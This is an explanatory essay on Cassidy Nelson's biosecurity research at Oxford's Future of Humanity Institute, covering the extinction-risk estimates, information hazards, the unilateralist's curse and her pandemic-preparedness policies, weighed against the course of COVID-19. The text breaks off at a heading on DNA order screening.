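# Cassidy Nelson's biosecurity research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

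## Nelson, the Oxford group and the danger of engineered pathogens

Cassidy Nelson is an Australian medical doctor who studied catastrophic pandemics at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) around 2019 and 2020. Her field is biosecurity, which in the narrow sense means protecting dangerous biological agents from theft and misuse. British policymakers also use the term to cover natural outbreaks. (Biosafety, a related field, deals with accidents.) She published little at FHI, mostly for policymakers: a magazine article on engineered pathogens, evidence to the UK Parliament, a proposal for a national institute, and a long interview, recorded as COVID-19 was spreading, about what governments should do. All of this work assumes that biotechnology is making it easier to start a pandemic worse than natural ones, and the urgency of her policies depends on whether that claim is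 sound.

Nelson took a first degree in neuroscience and developmental biology and then a medical degree at the University of Queensland, and later a Master of Public Health at Melbourne. She worked for more than five years in hospitals, laboratories and communicable disease control. In 2016, unsure which specialty to choose, she searched online for how to have more impact with her career and found 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. She told this story on the charity's podcast in February 2020, in an interview published as *Dr Cassidy Nelson on the twelve best ways to stop the next pandemic* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

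Nelson joined Michael Bonsall's Mathematical Ecology Research Group (MERG) at Oxford as a doctoral student in October 2018, according to MERG's profile page *Cassidy Nelson*, to model how far diagnostic tests would help control an outbreak of an unknown pathogen. Her FHI work was separate from the doctorate. Its start date is less certain, but a notice for a February 2019 talk, *Cassidy Nelson* (2019), lists her as an Affiliate Scholar of the institute. By June she was a Research Scholar, and she later co-led the biosecurity team. She then became head of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London organisation that works on extreme risks. CLTR's announcement of the appointment, from 2021 or later, does not give dates for her years at FHI, so the month she left is unconfirmed.

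The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement. The Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, in the middle of Nelson's most productive period there, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

### Who wrote what

Several ideas in Nelson's work came from her colleagues. In December 2017, before Nelson came to Oxford, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie discussed global catastrophic biological risk with diplomats at a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. The programme, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017), lists Millett as a Senior Research Fellow and Snyder-Beattie as Director of Research. The two also made the group's quantified argument for taking extreme biological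 risk seriously. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimated the chance of extinction and the cost of reducing it.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Gregory Lewis, Millett and colleagues asked how biologists should handle dangerous knowledge. Lewis, the lead author, also wrote *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a long guide to the field published by 80,000 Hours. In it he thanks Nelson, among many others, for comments and takes responsibility for the content himself. Bostrom introduced the idea of an information hazard in 2011, and the unilateralist's curse comes from a 2016 paper by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg.

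Nelson was the sole author of *Engineered pathogens* (2019), an article in the Biochemical Society's magazine, *The Biochemist*. She was also first author of a submission to Parliament, *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons* (2019), and wrote *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security* (2020) with Lewis. Judging by these publications, her role was largely to gather existing arguments and present them to scientists and governments.

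### What would count as a catastrophe

People in this field call the events that worry them most global catastrophic biological risks, or GCBRs, but they have not agreed on a threshold. The notice for Nelson's talk defines them as biological events that could alter humanity's long-term trajectory or end in extinction. Watson (2018), in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, set the threshold at a disaster too big for governments and the private sector to manage, and used the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as the benchmark. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a loose figure of 100 million deaths for a global catastrophe and reserved "existential risk" for the end of humanity.

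These definitions can classify the same event differently. Watson uses the 1918 pandemic as a benchmark, but it might not qualify under Nelson's wording, because it is hard to say that it changed humanity's long-term course. Nelson applied her standard strictly to the new coronavirus. On 11 February 2020, when there were about 43,000 confirmed cases and more than a thousand deaths, she told Wiblin and Harris that she did not think it was a GCBR, though she found it alarming as a test of preparedness.

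Nelson also sorts pandemics by origin, into natural, accidental and deliberate. Laboratory accidents have killed people, including the last person to die of smallpox, who caught it in 1978 while working on the floor above a Birmingham laboratory that was handling the virus. The distinction matters most for prevention, because measures that deter an attacker don't stop a virus from jumping from animals to people. Once a disease is spreading, the response is largely the same whatever its origin.

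Nelson questions the saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist, writing that new capabilities and falling costs "may challenge this notion in the coming century." The saying reflects the historical record, in which natural diseases have killed far more people than any human attacker. Smallpox killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, while the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, the most notorious biological attack of recent decades, killed five.

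An evolutionary mechanism supports her doubt. A pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, so evolution tends to trade deadliness against transmission. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count this among the sceptic's good reasons to think disease is unlikely to cause human extinction. Human designers don't face this pressure, so the death tolls of natural pandemics are a poor guide to what an engineered one could do. But no pathogen known to be engineered has yet caused a pandemic, so the argument relies on the mechanism alone.

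### Putting numbers on extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made three rough estimates of how likely disease is to end humanity, each based on a different kind of evidence.

The simplest estimate came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that an engineered one would.

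Another estimate used a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose analysts put the yearly chance of a global pandemic from an accident in American research on the most dangerous pathogens at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to account for deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to include the rest of the world, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause human extinction. That gives a yearly extinction risk between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷.

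The remaining estimate uses a power law in the sizes of wars and terrorist attacks. Biological or chemical attacks become about three times rarer with every tenfold rise in deaths. If this pattern holds up to five billion deaths, about one attack in 70,000 would reach that toll. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks that large lead to extinction, the yearly risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The same method applied to wars gave 5 × 10⁻⁷.

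They then estimated that bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to international standards, and keeping them there for a century, would cost about $250 billion, and assumed that this would reduce the risk of extinction by 1%. The cost of a life-year saved is C/(N × L × R), where C is the money spent, N the expected number of events in the century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the fraction of the risk removed. For extinction they set L at about 10¹⁶, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise be alive at any one time for the next 1.6 million years. With the lowest laboratory figure, N = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, the cost per life-year saved is $250 billion ÷ (1.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or roughly $1,600.

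| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, future generations counted in full | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law from past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

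If the $250 billion were spent on guarding against biological attacks that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people, each life-year saved would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million, by the same method and without discounting. They therefore conclude that even on the most pessimistic estimate, work to prevent extinction is at least a hundred times more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that all of this involves guesswork. They call the one-in-10,000 step "somewhat arbitrary" and say the true figure could be orders of magnitude different. The lowest and highest costs in the third column differ by a factor of more than 12,000. The survey row also combines answers to two different questions, with its low end taken from the one about natural pandemics and its high end from the one about engineered pandemics.

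They reply that a tiny best guess is not reassuring when it is uncertain. Suppose the best guess is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, eleven times the best guess. This argument is correct and is a good answer to someone who wants to round the risk down to zero, but it does not support the value chosen for R. The 1% reduction is an assumption with no measurement behind it, and if good health systems are useless against a pathogen designed to defeat them, the money buys no protection from extinction.

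L is also sensitive to how long humanity would otherwise survive. If something else would end humanity within a thousand years, L falls to 10¹³ and every figure in the third column rises a thousandfold.

The last column matters most for a government, because few finance ministries count people who will live a million years from now. At a 5% discount rate, the two more conservative estimates exceed $100,000 per life-year, the usual ceiling for health spending in rich countries, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that ordinary healthcare would then be better value. So the case for putting extinction risk first holds for people who give distant generations full weight, or who trust the conference survey. Nelson is in the first group. In her 2019 talk she argued that reducing biological threats is very cost-effective "given the potential long-term consequences", even if the probability of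 a GCBR is low.

### The argument in *The Biochemist*

In her June 2019 article, Nelson makes her case without invoking extinction. She was writing for working biochemists, and she opens with the potential benefits of synthetic biology, such as viruses that attack bacteria and might one day be used instead of antibiotics. Her warning then covers, in order, the price of DNA, the skill needed to make a pathogen, the number of people who could do it, and information.

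She writes that the price of synthetic DNA had fallen more than 250-fold in ten years, but gives no reference for the number. Even if it were exact, it would show little about how much cheaper it had become to make a virus, because that also takes trained people and a working laboratory, which do not get cheaper at the same rate.

The argument that engineered pathogens are dangerous relies largely on three experiments. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team in New York made infectious poliovirus without a natural sample, the first live virus built from published genetic data. Wimmer said he had wanted partly to show that biological weapons no longer required access to natural pathogens. In 2012 Ron Fouchier's group reported that H5N1 bird flu, which can kill people but seldom passes between them, could gain the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza.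 In 2018 two Canadian researchers published their recreation of horsepox, an extinct virus that does not infect people but is a close relative of smallpox. Their work suggested that the two laboratories still holding smallpox may no longer be its only possible source.

Each of the three cases undermines a different policy assumption. Locking up samples does not contain a virus that people can build, a natural pathogen's present limits are not permanent, and eradication, which had looked final, may be reversible.

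The experiments cannot show how easy this work is, because specialists did it each time and their success is weak evidence about what anyone else could do. Non-specialists lack tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Nelson grants that making viable microbes "still requires significant expertise", but argues that it requires less and less tacit knowledge as commercial services improve and information gets easier to find. She does not measure this decline. In the interview eight months later, she said she did not want to suggest that making a live virus is easy.

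History gives some support to scepticism about this danger. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie judge that neither it nor any other non-state group has so far had the capability to cause a biological catastrophe. AI models have since reopened the question of how much of the necessary skill a novice can get from them.

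If the skill barrier does fall, more people can act, and Nelson says some of them may have malicious intent. This part of the argument has the least support, because there is so little data on intent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which caused one death, and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anybody. Many of these were hoaxes or threats. They also count 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states in 85 years, most of them before the treaty that now bans such weapons, and find no evidence that any state programme tried to build one that could threaten humanity as a whole.

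The figures fit two explanations: hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack, or those who wanted to lacked the skill. The forecast depends heavily on which is right. A much larger pool of capable people adds little danger of attack if would-be attackers have always been few, but a great deal if lack of skill was what stopped them. The risk of accidents does not depend on this question, because a careless laboratory can cause one without anyone intending harm.

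### Dangerous knowledge

Nelson's most consequential argument is that biological information may now be a greater hazard than biological material for creating pathogens. Lewis and colleagues had made much the same point seven months earlier in a paper on her reading list. The reasoning follows from the poliovirus and horsepox work. If a skilled team can make a virus from its sequence, securing stored samples protects less than it used to. Unlike a vial, a sequence or method also cannot be recalled once it is public.

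Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Scientists normally defend publication by saying that the findings are correct, but true findings can still be hazardous. Much of the information is also useful. Work on how bird flu might adapt to mammals could help people watch for that change, so it is dual-use research, with both benefits and scope for harm. Lewis and colleagues propose that scientists think about the hazard before they begin the work, ask how much a result would help good actors and bad ones, and release it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. Scientists will judge these questions differently.

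That disagreement can lead to the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each act alone, so the one who most underrates the danger decides for everybody. Nelson gave the example that even if 99 out of 100 scientists think a piece of research is too risky, the one who disagrees can still publish it. In the interview she credited the point to Lewis.

A small calculation shows why such an outlier is likely. Suppose that publishing a result would do more harm than good, and that 100 scientists could each publish it. If each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 63%, even though none of them is reckless.

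The 63% figure assumes that the 100 scientists judge independently, but real scientists read the same papers and talk to one another. If all 100 shared a single judgment, the chance of publication would be 1%. If they fell into ten groups of ten, with each group sharing one judgment, it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%. Shared judgment therefore makes the mistake rarer, but when it happens, a whole group makes it at once. The chance can also exceed 63% if different scientists overlook different dangers, so that their errors seldom coincide. Nobody has measured the 1% chance of error assumed for each scientist, either. The calculation shows that caution among most scientists gives weak protection, but it doesn't predict how often dangerous papers appear.

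The calculation also assumes that publication would be a mistake. If the research would do good but most researchers are too cautious to publish it, one who publishes anyway benefits everyone, and the effect the calculation describes is then a good one.

The curse can affect journals as well as scientists. Nelson said that *Science* and a few other journals rejected the horsepox paper before *PLOS One* accepted it. She recalled that one of them did so because it could not handle the administrative burden of publishing something so controversial. So not all the rejections were judgments about the danger, and one acceptance was enough for the paper to be published despite them.

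In the article, Nelson concludes that the problem "can only be addressed through universal adherence" to community norms on dual-use research. "Only" seems too strong. The arithmetic shows why universal adherence is hard to achieve, and reducing the number of people who can act alone would also lower the risk. With ten independent decision-makers instead of a hundred, the 63% drops to just under 10%, even if nobody's judgment improves. A funder who can refuse a grant, or a committee that can stop an experiment, reduces the number who can act alone, and elsewhere in the article Nelson asks for oversight when scientists apply for money, run experiments and publish.

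## Detecting and containing an unknown disease

Nelson recorded her 80,000 Hours interview on 11 February 2020, while she was meeting British officials to advise them on pandemics. She described twelve policies that her research group wanted governments to adopt. Four concern the oversight of laboratories and risky research, and who in government should be responsible for it all. The other eight concern detection and response, and most of them aim to prepare for any pathogen instead of a specific one.

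Nelson wanted tests that can detect any pathogen, vaccine methods that adapt quickly to a new virus, drugs that work on many viruses, and plans that adjust to whatever disease arrives. Health systems mostly prepare for specific diseases they already know. Laboratories design a test for a known virus, companies develop a vaccine against it, and ministries write a plan for influenza. Nelson told Wiblin and Harris that governments spend in reaction to the last outbreak and then lose interest. She accepted that general-purpose tools are harder to build than specific ones, but thought their wider coverage made up for it.

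Nelson had already argued for steady funding in *Bridging Health and Security Sectors to Address High-Consequence Biological Risks* (2019), written with Michelle Nalabandian of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. They complained that neither health nor security leaders treated biological threats as a top priority. They wanted money in place before an outbreak, and a permanent United Nations post to coordinate the response to a deliberate or catastrophic one. They also suggested tying World Bank funding to measurable improvements in a country's ability to respond. The health and security sectors have a practical reason to cooperate, since doctors would probably see the first victims of an attack.

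### Her reading of COVID-19

Nelson judged that the new coronavirus was not a GCBR, but she thought containment was unlikely. China had already confirmed about five times as many cases as the whole SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which had just over 8,000. She thought the disease might either peak and vanish or become endemic and return in waves like other coronaviruses. She also suspected it was already spreading undetected outside China. Testing was generally limited to patients with a link to Wuhan or a confirmed case, or with severe unexplained pneumonia, so it would miss mild cases caught locally.

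Most of this held up. Containment failed, the virus was spreading unnoticed in several countries, and it became endemic. Whether she was right that it was not a GCBR depends on the definition. In *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, Sharma et al. put excess deaths in 2020–2023 at more than 28 million. That is well below the 100 million that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, but it is harder to rule out that the pandemic met Watson's threshold of a disaster too big to manage.

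Nelson was too cautious when asked whether people should keep enough food to stay at home for weeks. She hesitated to suggest that this outbreak would get that far, and Britain locked down six weeks later. She was also too pessimistic in wondering whether "19th century public health just doesn't work", meaning isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. By late March, China was reporting almost no local transmission. These methods could stop even this virus, but only on a scale, and with a level of social disruption, that few governments would sustain.

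### The cost of a late start

Nelson said that the world takes about 20 days on average to notice an outbreak of a new disease. If cases double every five days, they double four times in that period and multiply by 2⁴ = 16. More generally, a lag of L days with a doubling time of D days multiplies cases by 2^(L/D). Halving the lag to ten days would cut the factor from 16 to 4. If cases doubled every three days instead, they would multiply by about 100 in 20 days.

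Her figure matches one from Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*. They timed 342 outbreaks from the first symptoms or hospital visit to discovery, and found a median of 20 days, with regional medians from 5 days in the Western Pacific to 27 in Africa. But most of the outbreaks were of familiar diseases, with cholera alone making up more than a quarter, and the researchers left out laboratory accidents and attacks. The 20-day figure is therefore a weak guide to how long a new pathogen would go unnoticed. That could well be longer, because nobody would have a test for it.

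The public may not learn of an outbreak when it is discovered. In the same data, the median time to a public announcement was 32 days. By then, cases would have grown 84-fold if they doubled every five days.

SARS is Nelson's main example of poor detection. Doctors had no test at first and diagnosed patients by their symptoms, using a World Health Organization (WHO) definition that, she said, picked up only 26% of cases. Rainer, Cameron and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluation of WHO criteria for identifying patients with severe acute respiratory syndrome*, reported the same figure from a screening clinic in Hong Kong. Of 556 people there who had been in contact with a SARS patient, 97 had the disease, and the WHO criteria identified about 25 of them. The criteria correctly cleared 96% of the people without SARS, so their overall accuracy was 83% even though they missed most of the patients.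 The study covered a single clinic that saw people before they entered hospital, and the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 36%.

Health services contained SARS anyway, though Nelson thought they were partly lucky. Patients do not seem to have spread the virus before they had symptoms, and hospitals cut the time from first symptoms to isolation to under two days. Most patients also infected only about one other person, while a few "super-spreaders" infected many, so strict isolation could end the outbreak. COVID-19 was harder to contain because people passed it on before they felt ill or without ever feeling ill.

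### Reading everything in a sample

Nelson's first policy was to change how hospitals test. The standard method, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to detect. It is sensitive, but someone has to know the pathogen and design a test for it beforehand. For COVID-19 that took only a few weeks, because the virus was so similar to SARS.

Metagenomic sequencing requires no such choice. A machine reads all the genetic material in the sample, and software removes the human part, which Nelson put at about 98%, and compares the rest with a database of known organisms. Any sequence without a match may come from a new organism. Nelson was most interested in nanopore sequencing, in which a strand of DNA passes through a tiny pore in a protein and the machine identifies each chemical letter by its electrical signal. Hospitals could begin by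 testing patients with severe, unexplained pneumonia, then test others as sequencing got cheaper.

She acknowledged that the chemicals were expensive, the readings were less accurate than those of other sequencing methods, and an ordinary emergency doctor could not interpret the results. She proposed prizes for cheaper chemicals and more accurate readings, and agreed that a promise from the National Health Service (NHS) to buy machines once they were good enough would be a strong incentive. Poorer countries might make the chemicals themselves under licence.

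Nelson also researched the problem herself. Her Oxford profile page, *Cassidy Nelson*, describes a study of COVID-19 in a British community that tested three kinds of diagnostic tool, with a focus on nanopore sequencing. In her doctoral thesis, *Detection for novel pathogen pandemics* (2023), she compared four approaches to measuring how many people in a community were infected early in the pandemic. She had called for a similar study in the interview, to find out how many people had mild infections or no symptoms, a number needed to calculate how deadly a new disease is.

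The technology has since improved a good deal. According to *Promises and pitfalls of long-read sequencing for resolving microbial complexity* (2026), one nanopore method for respiratory samples takes seven hours in total and gives its first automated report after 30 minutes of sequencing. After two hours of sequencing, it detected 90% of bacterial infections with no false positives. Several British intensive care units now use such tests routinely, and *DNA sequencing for microbial surveillance in cystic fibrosis airways* (2026) describes plans to extend pilot services to as many as 30 NHS sites by 2028/2029. This is still far short of Nelson's goal of a test in every hospital. The accuracy figures also come from known bacteria, which are easier to identify than a virus that is in no database.

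A better test might also gain less time than Nelson hoped. In *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* (2023), Liu, Lee and colleagues simulated what would have happened if Wuhan's hospitals had already been screening patients for new pathogens. They estimated that doctors would have discovered COVID-19 three days earlier, after about 2,300 cases instead of 3,400, whereas Nelson had hoped to catch a new disease in its first handful of cases.

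A simplified version of their calculation shows why the gain is so small. Suppose that a fraction p of infected people reach hospital and get the test, and that hospitals need d positive results to recognise an outbreak. About d/p people have caught the disease by the time those d patients are infected. But the patients reach hospital and get their results later. If that delay lasts g rounds of transmission, and each infected person infects R others, the total grows to roughly (d/p) × Rᵍ. With five positives needed, 5% of infected people in hospital, R = 2.5 and a delay of three rounds, the outbreak has reached about 1,600 cases when it is recognised. Even a perfect test would not shorten the time between infection and illness. Testing mild cases as well, as Nelson wanted, would raise p, but it would require far more tests.

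The result is specific to diseases like COVID-19, which put few people in hospital and spread fast. For HIV, which spreads for years before it makes people seriously ill, Liu and colleagues estimated that hospital screening could have led to discovery 110 weeks earlier.

Many countries also lack a formal way to report a disease that has no name. Nelson's thesis covers public health surveillance in 195 countries and finds public evidence of systems that account for novel diseases in only a minority. *National Surveillance for Novel Diseases*, a 2023 preprint, puts the number at 73. Public documents may understate or overstate what a country can do. The US National Academies cite an evaluation in which countries' preparedness scores did not correlate with how fast they detected COVID-19 or how many people died.

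### Searching for pathogens outside hospitals

Nelson's seventh policy extends sequencing to environmental samples from airport air, public transport and wild animals that come into contact with people. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tried something similar with BioWatch, a network of machines that sample the air in its cities. BioWatch cost billions of dollars, broke down often and raised many false alarms. Nelson recalled that it could test for only about eight pathogens. She thought the idea was ahead of its time and that metagenomic sequencing could remove that limit.

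Sequencing is not limited to a fixed list of pathogens, but it could cause more false alarms. The environment is full of undescribed viruses, most of them harmless to people, and Nelson acknowledged that it is hard to tell from a genome whether a virus can infect a human cell. She expected more sampling to establish what is normal and make real threats stand out, but said this would need massive investment in infrastructure. Wiblin was more sceptical of this idea than of the others.

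Parts of it now exist. O'Connor (2026) reported on air sampling between October 2023 and August 2024 in *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*. PCR found the COVID-19 virus in 98% of samples and influenza A in 17%. The influenza results rose and fell with national case data, but the COVID-19 results did not track other surveillance, perhaps because the virus was present too consistently for changes to show. Sequencing detected 30 viral species, but the method enriches samples for chosen targets, so the search was still targeted.

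More effort has gone into monitoring sewage. The company Biobot ran a metagenomic programme during the 2026 football World Cup. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes the programme as a test of whether surveillance would notice a disease that visitors brought in. SecureBio Detection, an American early-warning project, has grown from a concept to a running system. In *Transcript* (2026), its leader, Kaufman, says he first came across the idea in a list of projects by Ethan Alley and Nelson's former colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie.

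Sewage monitoring works much less well in large cities, where the signal from a few infected people disappears in the waste. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, it would have found COVID-19 in Wuhan later than doctors did. It did better with smaller populations and with diseases such as polio, in which most infected people have no symptoms. *Cost effective pandemic preparedness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that continuous surveillance probably saves fewer lives per dollar than the best global health charities, while faster vaccine development probably matches them.

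Officials have nonetheless become more ambitious. In October, WHO (2026) announced a strategy to enable every country, by 2030, to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours of their appearance. Most infections cause no symptoms in the first 24 hours, so the goal is achievable only if the time is counted from when patients fall ill. Even then, 24 hours is far shorter than the median of 20 days. Cooke writes in *Preparing for the unknown* that the technology for finding unexpected pathogens exists but that health services have used it only on a small scale.

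### Vaccines and drugs

When Nelson gave the interview, most vaccines took 10 to 15 years to develop. She wanted governments to fund platforms, methods that developers can reuse for each new vaccine, changing little beyond the part specific to the virus. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body founded in 2017, was already aiming to have a vaccine candidate ready for testing within 16 weeks of detecting a new pathogen, and a million doses within 30 weeks. Nelson pointed out that nobody had ever done this, and that it would still be too slow for the pandemics that worried her most. She hoped for a vaccine in four weeks.

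COVID-19 was a strong test of this proposal, and platforms passed it. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna gave its vaccine to a first volunteer on 16 March, a little over nine weeks later. But when CEPI's 30 weeks ran out in early August, the leading Western vaccines had only just entered their final trials. Britain became the first country to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, after almost 47 weeks. The design stage easily beat the target, and most of the remaining time went on proving that the vaccines were safe and effective and on making them.

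COVID-19 vaccines were also easier to develop quickly because research on SARS and on MERS, a related disease, had already shown which part of a coronavirus a vaccine should target. Researchers would not have that head start with a virus from an unfamiliar family, and even nine weeks would be slow for a virus that killed far more people. CEPI and several governments have since adopted the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines ready for use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat, which is less than a third of the time COVID-19 vaccines took.

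Her third policy, broad-spectrum antivirals, has produced fewer results. Antibiotics can attack structures that many bacteria share and human cells lack. Viruses reproduce using the machinery of human cells, so a drug that blocks the process can easily harm the patient, and most antivirals work on only a few viruses. Nelson mentioned two existing drugs that seemed to help against the new coronavirus and thought doctors had mostly been lucky to have them. In June 2020, dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that calms the immune system, became the first drug shown in trials to reduce COVID-19 deaths. This fits her remark that the immune response can do more damage than the virus. Drugs that target the patient's immune response may be a more practical broad-spectrum treatment than a drug that kills many viruses.

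### Plans and rehearsals

Nelson's fourth policy was a national pandemic plan that does not assume the disease will be influenza. Influenza plans rely on existing vaccines and drugs that countries can adapt. A general plan would start from features of the disease, such as how it spreads, how fast, and how long people are infected before they show symptoms. It would also set trigger points for changing strategy. Most hospitals already run at more than 95% of capacity, she said, so they could not handle a severe pandemic just by providing more of the usual care. Bringing every patient in can also spread the disease. In Taiwan, more than half of SARS patients caught it in hospital. She suggested testing and treating mild cases at home, and staying able to start making gloves, masks and antibiotics domestically if imports stopped.

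The UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, chaired by Heather Hallett, largely agreed with her. In its first report, published in July 2024, the inquiry found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza, was too inflexible for COVID-19, so ministers virtually abandoned it. Hospitals and care homes also ran short of protective equipment in spring 2020, as Nelson had feared.

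A better document might not have been enough, so her eleventh policy was for governments to hold regular tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented outbreak and find out where their plans fail. She had seen senior officials discover in such exercises that a vaccine would not arrive within weeks. But she admitted that it was unclear how often exercises change policy, and she thought follow-through depended on money.

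British experience supports that doubt. In 2016 officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. Alice drew attention to contact tracing and quarantine, which Britain had to improvise four years later. The Inquiry recommended a full national exercise at least every three years, and in autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history. Regular exercises are the easier half of Nelson's proposal to adopt, since after Alice the government did not act on what it had learned.

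### Borders and information

Nelson wanted governments to work out in advance when the benefits of a travel ban would outweigh its harms. From research on the 2009 swine flu, she concluded that stopping more than 90% of travel from the source of an outbreak delays its peak by about three weeks and does not reduce the number of cases. The delay is short because a 90% cut still lets in a tenth of the infections, and a growing epidemic makes up a tenfold difference in about 3.3 doublings, or 17 days if cases double every five days. Stopping 99% of travel would add only another 17 days.

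Bans also cause harm beyond lost trade. Travellers may hide where they have been, which makes cases harder to find, and a country that expects a ban has a reason not to look for cases.

Early research on COVID-19 supported her. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak*, Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated that even a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China would only modestly slow the epidemic unless countries also reduced transmission at home. Nelson allowed that an island might be an exception if it closed its borders almost completely before the disease took hold, but she expected even this would most likely just delay cases.

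New Zealand showed how valuable a delay can be. It closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, eliminated the virus with a strict lockdown, and reopened in stages in 2022 after vaccinating most of its people. It had few or no excess deaths over those three years. Nelson had argued that a three-week delay gains little when a vaccine is more than a year away. That is right for a partial ban, but a country that can keep the virus out until a vaccine arrives gains much more. Her second policy, developing vaccines faster, would shorten that wait and so strengthens the case for the border closures she doubted.

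The incentive to hide cases also affects her sixth policy, data sharing. China had released the virus's genome quickly, but not the dates patients fell ill or the number of people tested, which outside experts needed to judge how deadly and widespread the disease was. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report outbreaks, required governments to give certain information to WHO but did not require them to publish it. Nelson wanted countries to agree in peacetime to release anonymous case data. She also wanted them to share live samples quickly, despite some risk, because she thought vaccine developers needed the virus itself. The need was smaller than she believed, since Moderna designed its vaccine from the published genome alone, but laboratories still used live virus to check that vaccines worked.

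Governments have since changed the rules, but not in the way she most wanted. Amendments to the regulations, which the United States rejected, took effect in September 2025 and created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". In May 2025 WHO's members also adopted a pandemic agreement, but left its most disputed part, how countries share pathogens and the resulting vaccines, to an annex to be negotiated later. Neither text requires governments to publish detailed case data during an outbreak, and a government that reports early still risks the travel bans that Nelson warned about.

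## Overseeing risky research and organising UK biosecurity

Nelson's other four policies aim to prevent accidents and misuse. She wanted laboratories to disclose their accidents, DNA companies to check their orders, and reviewers to weigh the dangers of research before scientists carry it out or publish it. She also wanted governments to put someone in charge of these measures.

### Disclosing laboratory accidents

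Nelson worried most about laboratories at the two highest levels of biosafety, where staff handle pathogens that can cause epidemics. She told Wiblin and Harris that laboratories around the world reveal little about how often accidents happen, and that governments can't do much about the problem without that information. Nelson and Lewis cite the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, which came from a British laboratory site, and the 1977 influenza pandemic, whose strain was so close to samples from the 1950s that people probably contributed to its return. In *A New National Purpose*, the former British politicians Blair and Hague (2025) count 309 documented laboratory-acquired infections and 16 documented escapes of pathogens between 2000 and 2021, but nobody knows how many cases went undocumented.

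Publishing an accident report is cheap, but the laboratory may then face embarrassment, closure, or legal claims if an infection spreads beyond its staff. Nelson approved when the authorities shut down a US military laboratory at Fort Detrick over safety breaches, but she conceded that the prospect of closure gives staff a reason to keep quiet. She left open how much of the accident data should be public.

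Under-reporting would also make the published figures misleading. If one laboratory has 40 accidents a year and reports a quarter of them, while another has 20 and reports three-quarters, the public sees 10 accidents at the first and 15 at the second, and concludes that the more dangerous laboratory is safer. Aviation regulators have long dealt with this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes and publishing the lessons without names. British laboratories must already report serious releases to the workplace safety regulator, so in Britain Nelson's policy would mainly add publication.

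Wiblin suggested making laboratories liable for outbreaks they cause and requiring them to insure against the cost, so that dangerous work would carry a high premium. Nelson saw some merit in this but said it was complicated. Insurers would need accident rates, which laboratories don't disclose, and no insurer could cover the worst case. Blair and Hague estimated that COVID-19 cost the UK alone at least £310 billion.

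### Screening orders for DNA

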